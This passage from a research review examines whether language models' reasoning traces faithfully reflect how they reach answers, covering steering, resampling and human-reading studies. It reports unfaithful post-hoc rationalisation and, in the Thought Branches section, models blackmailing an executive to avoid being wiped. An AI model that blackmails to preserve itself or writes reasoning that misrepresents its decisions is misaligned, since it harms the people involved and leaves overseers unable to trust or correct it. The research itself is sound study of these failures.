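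In the Messi case, the model may have read its answer from the false premise, so the effect could have passed through the trace. When the premises were correct, the answer must have come from somewhere else. But the steering was still on while the model wrote its answer, and may have pushed it directly towards "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this. Switching the steering off just before the answer would help to separate these routes, but they leave that to future work. Their experiment shows that the direction can influence answers, but not that the information present at the colon normally does.

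Results from GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, show that a probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 on anachronisms, but steering flipped hardly any more answers than the control did.

Steering worked better on tool decisions. Esakkiraja and colleagues give a range of 7% to 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model and benchmark. These are the rates at the strongest setting, with 100 test cases for each:

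| Model | Benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, the user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play songs. Under steering, it noted the same limitation in its trace, but then treated the volume control as if it could play the song and set the volume to 100.

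Esakkiraja and colleagues take such traces as evidence that the model rationalises a decision it has already made. However, they added the direction throughout the trace, so steering could have changed the reasoning, which then changed the decision. Qwen3-4B was also harder to steer with its reasoning turned off, with the rate of induced calls on When2Call falling from 62% to 29%. This suggests some of the effect passes through the trace, although reasoning also gives the steering more tokens to act on.

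*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested the opposite intervention, removing the direction associated with the answer's token. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for one 7-billion-parameter model and up to 55% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The result supports a causal role for the direction, but removing it could also make that token harder to write, regardless of how the model arrived at its answer.

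### What the trace still contributes

Cox and colleagues also tested the trace directly, on 50 questions that each model had answered correctly in each task. In one version, they replaced the trace with an ellipsis. In the other, they had GPT-5 make small changes to the trace so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives averages over the five models:

| Task | Answers changed with no trace | Answers changed with a wrong trace |
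|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 6% | 32% |

Removing the trace changed more than 20% of answers in only two cases, both on sports (52% for Gemma 2 9B and 32% for the smallest Qwen model). Cox and colleagues conclude that most answers were formed before the trace. But few answers changed on logical deduction, even though the probe had the most trouble finding an early answer there. The model can still work out the answer after the ellipsis, when it has to write it down. The test therefore shows that a model can answer without writing out its reasoning, but not that it already had the answer at the colon.

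Wrong traces had the most effect on anachronisms, even though the probe could decode the early answer almost perfectly there. An early answer is therefore one predictive source among several, and the text of the trace can override it. The probe's accuracy is not a good guide to how easily the trace will override the early answer, since the probe was just as accurate on social acceptability, where far fewer answers changed.

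Comparing a model's answers with and without a reasoning trace is also a poor way to measure whether the trace is faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that the answers agreed mostly on questions where the model had a strong initial belief, and that unfaithful reasoning was more common where that belief was weak.

On harder questions, the model often settles on an answer partway through the trace. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. They used only traces that made a large difference, which excluded questions the model could already answer correctly without a trace. The model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. This boundary often came after 13% to 23% of the trace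 for Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B.

They describe the rest of the trace as epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition mathematics problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it, the model kept its answer 61% of the time. When they left the first part intact and altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer 95% of the time. When they altered half the numbers instead, it kept its answer 27% and 72% of the time, respectively.

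The comparison is biased toward their conclusion, because a model that reads altered text after the boundary still has an intact calculation before it. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the later text has some effect. The results support the weaker claim that much of a trace can be redundant after an earlier part of it has produced the answer, not that the answer is fixed before the trace begins.

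Reasoning can also reverse a model's early leaning. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Nine of the ten correct answers came when the model reasoned first. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the written answer, the oracle output "walk" for 10 of 16 responses that recommended walking and 5 of 6 that recommended driving, compared with only 17% of the time for unrelated prompts.

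These samples are tiny, and the oracle may be responding to the short distance in the question rather than to a decision. Its accuracy also depended on how the question to it was worded. When Jo gave it activations that included the written answer "walk", it identified the answer in 11 of 16 cases when asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model would give.

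### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used only the models' outputs to look for answers fixed before the reasoning was written. Unlike the hint studies, they put nothing in the prompt to suggest an answer. They asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", in separate conversations, ten times each. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

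Gemini 2.5 Flash said no in 198 of 200 responses when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly that they are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200 responses. In one of these, it argued that the comparison makes no sense for places on different continents. Arcuschin and colleagues call this implicit post-hoc rationalization. They think the model has an unstated bias towards yes or no on a type of question and writes arguments to fit it.

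A pair counted as unfaithful if the model was at least 50 percentage points less accurate on one version than on the other, and if its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. Of 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49%, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04%. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. The rates fell after stricter filtering removed ambiguous questions, for which the same answer to both versions could be reasonable.

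The wording of a question may instead affect which facts a model recalls. Recall from the weights can depend on the order of the names, as the reversal curse shows. If a model recalls the wrong release date for a film in one version of a question and reasons correctly from it, the trace does produce the wrong answer. In the typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved changed facts but no change of argument. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the selection of facts is motivated even in these pairs, because the errors favour the model's bias. However, their counting rule excludes pairs whose errors go against that bias.

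Recall can't explain the 18% of pairs in which the facts stayed the same and the argument changed. A probe also found some of the bias in the activations before the reasoning began. These findings support post-hoc rationalization in a minority of a small number of cases, mostly in models not trained to reason at length.

A related fault appears in answers to hard mathematics problems. One problem was to find the positive integers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that a careful examination ruled out every n above 1. Its final answer, n = 1, was correct, but the written steps didn't establish it, so at least part of the answer must have come from somewhere else.

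### When accuracy improves and the reasoning gets worse

A model that learns to give better answers with worse reasoning seems to choose its answers first and justify them afterwards. Liu and colleagues deliberately produced such a model by putting the answer in its prompt. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary distillation has the same effect by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's solutions to medical exam questions. Its accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, and from 74.7% to 84.4% when they took the most common of 64 answers. But the share of reasoning steps that another model judged factually wrong rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them also found more errors after training.

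The error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, so wrong final answers don't account for the decline. Most of the improvement in the majority vote came from questions where the correct option had been the second most common answer. A small shift in probability was enough to make it the most common, and that didn't require the model to get the medical details right.

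Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the model was choosing its answer first. They cut each trace after successive steps, added "The answer is (" and measured the probability of the option that the model eventually chose, right or wrong. They also recorded the step at which that option took a clear and lasting lead:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the eventual answer before the trace | 0.75 | 0.64 |
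| Average step at which the answer settled | 1.35 | 1.69 |
| Lowest probability during the trace | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Steps that corrected or backtracked | 6.8% | 8.2% |

All four measures moved opposite to what answer-first reasoning would predict. Distillation made the model's answers settle later, so a greater tendency to choose an answer before reasoning can't explain why its reasoning got worse. Jiang and colleagues go further and reject the idea that the trace is only a decorative justification.

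The figures after training still don't rule out early answers. With four options, a probability of 0.64 before the trace is far above chance, and answers settled on average before the end of the second step. Many of these answers may have come from the question alone, and only the less certain ones may have depended on what the model wrote.

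## Which earlier steps each step uses, and whether readers can tell

The experiments on early answers measured when a model's final answer becomes predictable. In a derivation, each step must also depend on the earlier steps it appears to use. In the a, b, c calculation, the 14 should depend on the line that gives b, which should depend on the line that gives a. Researchers test these links by removing or replacing one step of a trace and checking which later steps change.

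### Regenerating a trace from one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, introduced a method called counterfactual resampling. They cut a trace just before one sentence and had the model continue it 100 times, then did the same from just after the sentence. In the first set of continuations the model usually writes something else in place of the sentence, but sometimes it writes the same thing in other words. Bogdan and colleagues discarded those cases, using a small language model to compare the meanings. The importance of the sentence is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence

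D(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with the sentence).

Suppose 90% of the continuations with the sentence end in the answer 19 and the rest in 20. Without the sentence, 40% end in 19 and 60% in 20. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. If the sentence doesn't change the answers, its importance is zero.

They applied this to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on competition mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that led the model to backtrack, affected the answer most, while calculations and recalled facts affected it less. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

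Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence gave a different ranking, in which calculations changed the answer most. The two results are compatible because the answer needs the number that a calculation supplies, but a model that has planned the calculation will usually redo it if someone removes the first attempt.

In one trace, the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The right answer is 19, because 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit needs only three bits. A few lines later, the model suggests converting the number to decimal instead, and this sentence has the highest importance in the trace. Forcing the model to answer immediately after that sentence doesn't reveal its importance, because the model has only proposed the conversion at that point.

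The same continuations give a score for each pair of sentences:

importance(i → j) = P(j appears, with i kept) − P(j appears, with i replaced),

where j "appears" if some later sentence has nearly the same meaning. In another trace, the model works out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. One sentence adds up the 4s: 48 in the units place, 50 in the tens and 89 in the hundreds. Much later, the model decides to check the hundreds place again. A reader would link these sentences, because the second rechecks a number from the first. Yet the first sentence makes the second less likely, by 0.22. A sentence's effect on whether another one appears can therefore differ from whether the second uses the first one's content.

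These scores also include indirect effects that pass through the sentences in between. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the predictions in each later sentence changed. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial given that the measures are noisy and capture partly different things, but it means that which links are found depends a good deal on the method.

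Resampling may also understate the role of calculations, because the model that compares meanings can rate two sentences as very similar when only their numbers differ. The method would then discard the replacements that best test whether the numbers matter.

### Ideas that return after deletion

If an experimenter deletes "b = 7" and lets the model continue, the model may work out b again and write it on the next line. The answer then stays at 14, even if the model always calculates it from a written 7, so a single deletion understates how much the answer depends on the written value. A single deletion can also make the effect appear to come from the wrong place in the trace. If a trace states an idea three times, deleting the first statement may not change the answer, while deleting the last one does because the model has no later chance to restate it.

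Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address this by repeatedly deleting the idea. They regenerate the trace from the chosen sentence and find the closest match to that sentence in the new text. If the match is similar enough, they regenerate again from that point, until the idea stops coming back. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never appears.

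They tested this on 20 traces from each of four reasoning models, all ending in blackmail. In the scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. With a single deletion, every kind of sentence seemed about equally important. With the stricter measure, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of deletion and had almost no effect on the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003).

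The high score for plans may partly result from how it is measured. A trace that never mentions threatening the executive will rarely end in a threat, whatever caused the model to drop the idea. Keeping only such traces therefore selects for a different outcome as well as removing a sentence. The low score for self-preservation doesn't have this problem, because the traces that never mention self-preservation still ended much as before.

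Macar and colleagues also compared inserted sentences that the model could plausibly have written at that point with sentences written by hand or taken from other traces. In the blackmail scenario, the model's own sentences sometimes had large effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail, while the others mostly had little or no effect. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a step doesn't matter. In mathematics, however, models ignored their own sentences more often than handwritten ones (32.3% versus 9.2%), judging by the text just after the insertion.

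Resampling also helps show whether an unmentioned hint acts through the trace, which the hint studies left open. Macar and colleagues chose 40 multiple-choice questions and, for each, a trace in which the model gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They copied progressively longer parts of the trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The hinted answer became more common as the copied part grew, usually gradually, with no single sentence responsible. So the text of the trace can carry the bias, though any trace that argues for a wrong answer might have this effect, and the researchers selected traces that ended in one.

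### Can readers identify the links?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier steps a model depends on. They used traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school mathematics problems, which both models solved. To test whether a sentence depended on an earlier one, they removed only the earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again. They always took the most probable token, so that only the removal could change the result. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. Levy and colleagues counted a rating of 2 or lower as dependence and 8 or higher as independence, and excluded the cases in between.

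Eighty people with university degrees then received 50 questions each. Every question showed the problem and the trace up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Exactly one of the four changed the target when removed, and participants were asked to identify it. As a hint, they also saw how the target would begin without that sentence. The best performers earned a bonus.

On average, people chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Having a scientific background, more education or familiarity with reasoning traces made no significant difference, and neither did thinking for longer. People were correct 37.8% of the time on traces from DeepSeek-R1, but only 20.9% of the time on traces from Qwen3, which is worse than guessing.

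People agreed with each other much more often than they matched the test's answers. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the people chose the same sentence, but that choice was right on only 40% of those questions. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions.) Across all 50 questions, the most popular choice was also right 40% of the time. Readers evidently share an idea of how a trace fits together, but it often differs from what the deletions show.

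The example question in the paper suggests why. James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." For a reader looking for where the distance came from, the obvious choice is the earlier sentence that restates the problem. But the distance is also in the question, so the model can still read it there when the restatement is deleted. The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model begins a different sentence, about what to find first. The deletion test finds the sentence that prompted the model to mention the distance at this point.

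In another question, the target is "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." Most people correctly chose "Let me calculate 25% of 16." Without that sentence, the model begins "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25…" and seems to be doing the same calculation another way. The test counts this as a changed step, although the result should be the same.

A tiny change in probability can also replace a whole sentence when the model always takes the most probable token. Resampling 100 times would show whether deleting a step nearly always changes the next sentence or the model was already close to writing a different one. The study is good evidence that people can't predict which deletion will change a model's next sentence, at least on easy problems with many restatements. It didn't test whether people can follow the argument or find a mistake in it.

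### Graphs of what follows from what

Some researchers have a language model read a finished trace and draw a semantic dependency graph, with a node for each step and an arrow from each step to those that depend on it. The arrows in *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) show whether a later step requires the earlier one, gets useful context from it, or only repeats it. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 kinds of arrow, including inference, verification and backtracking.

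Such graphs can be reliable descriptions of the text. In *ReasoningFlow*, four researchers who had designed the labelling scheme applied it to 31 traces, with two people labelling each trace. Their agreement on the links was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Readers who hadn't designed the scheme might agree less. A language model was much less accurate, scoring 0.65 out of 1 against the human labels, but this rose to 0.87 when people checked and edited its output.

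The graphs can also be useful without describing how the model works. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to predict from the graph alone whether an answer was correct. It was right for 65% to 71% of traces on hard science questions, depending on which model wrote the traces. They note that their analysis of which steps matter explains this network's predictions, not the language model's. Zhou and colleagues used their graphs to give more training credit to steps that later steps depend on. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this shortened one 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 8% to 31% and slightly improved its accuracy.

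When labelling links, all of these projects assume that each link runs from an earlier step to a later one. Banfi and colleagues, for example, ask their labelling model only about pairs in which the possible parent comes first, although they then merge repeated steps, which can create loops in the finished graph. The assumption is reasonable for a trace, because a model can't read a line it hasn't written yet, but an arrow may not match the order in which the model worked things out. In the trace where Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the user's suggested answer, the model got 0.8 from the suggested 4, but a graph of the trace would have an arrow from 0.8 to the final 4.

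Two studies compare the graphs with what models use. Lee and colleagues found that step-to-step causal scores of the kind that Bogdan and colleagues introduced do not reflect the links in the text. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* measures the gap as a proportion. For each step, a language model picks out parents, a minimal set of earlier steps from which, together with the question, the step follows. The paper then divides the information that the earlier steps give about the new one into two parts:

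- I(step; parents | question), which comes from the parents;
- I(step; other earlier steps | question, parents), which the other steps add.

Here *I* is mutual information under the model's own predictions. The second part is the dependence that the graph doesn't explain. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, it made up 18% to 26% of the total over whole traces, depending on the dataset, but only 3% to 5% for the final answer.

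Some of the unexplained dependence is probably harmless, because earlier text also helps a model predict notation, formatting and phrasing, which aren't part of the argument. A low unexplained share, however, doesn't establish which source the model used. In the third version of the a, b, c calculation, the last line follows from "b = a + 4 = 7" and the rule for c, but it also follows from "answer: 14". Either can serve as the minimal set, and the graph can include only one. If the model can predict 14 with certainty from either source, the other adds no information, so the unexplained share is zero whichever one the model used.

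### Whether a step follows and whether the model used it

A reader can check from the text alone whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps. The page-number trace fails this check because it gives 48 page numbers ending in 4 between 1 and 488, and so a difference of 89. The correct count is 49, which makes the difference 90. A reader can also notice when a conclusion has no support, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet claimed to have ruled out every n above 1 after trying one example.

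A step can be valid even if the model didn't use it. Every line of the third version is valid, even if the model only copied the 14. An invalid step can also affect later steps if the model carries its wrong number forward. Lee and colleagues report that reasoning models don't use most of their erroneous steps to derive the final answer, but they count a step as used if a path in the graph connects it to the answer. This shows that the written argument doesn't need those steps. Only an intervention could show that the model didn't use them.

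In the clearest interventions, researchers predict a specific new result. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, had Qwen3-4B follow chains of two to six look-ups among invented names, writing down each name it reached. For each step, they prepared a replacement name that would lead to a different, known answer. Replacing the name in the text produced that answer in 88.2% of cases. Replacing only the activations at the name, in one layer, produced it in 76.9%, compared with about 11% for replacements at a random position.

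Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its steps. The activation test may instead understate it, because the original name can still influence later tokens through the layers before the replacement. By either measure, the model usually used the names it wrote. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did so less on longer chains. Its activation test succeeded in 68% of cases for two look-ups but only 30% for six.

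These chains are unusually easy to test because each written name has one clear role. In ordinary traces, a result often appears several times, so an experimenter who changes the written value of b has to change every copy. Otherwise, the answer might stay the same only because the model read a copy the experimenter missed.
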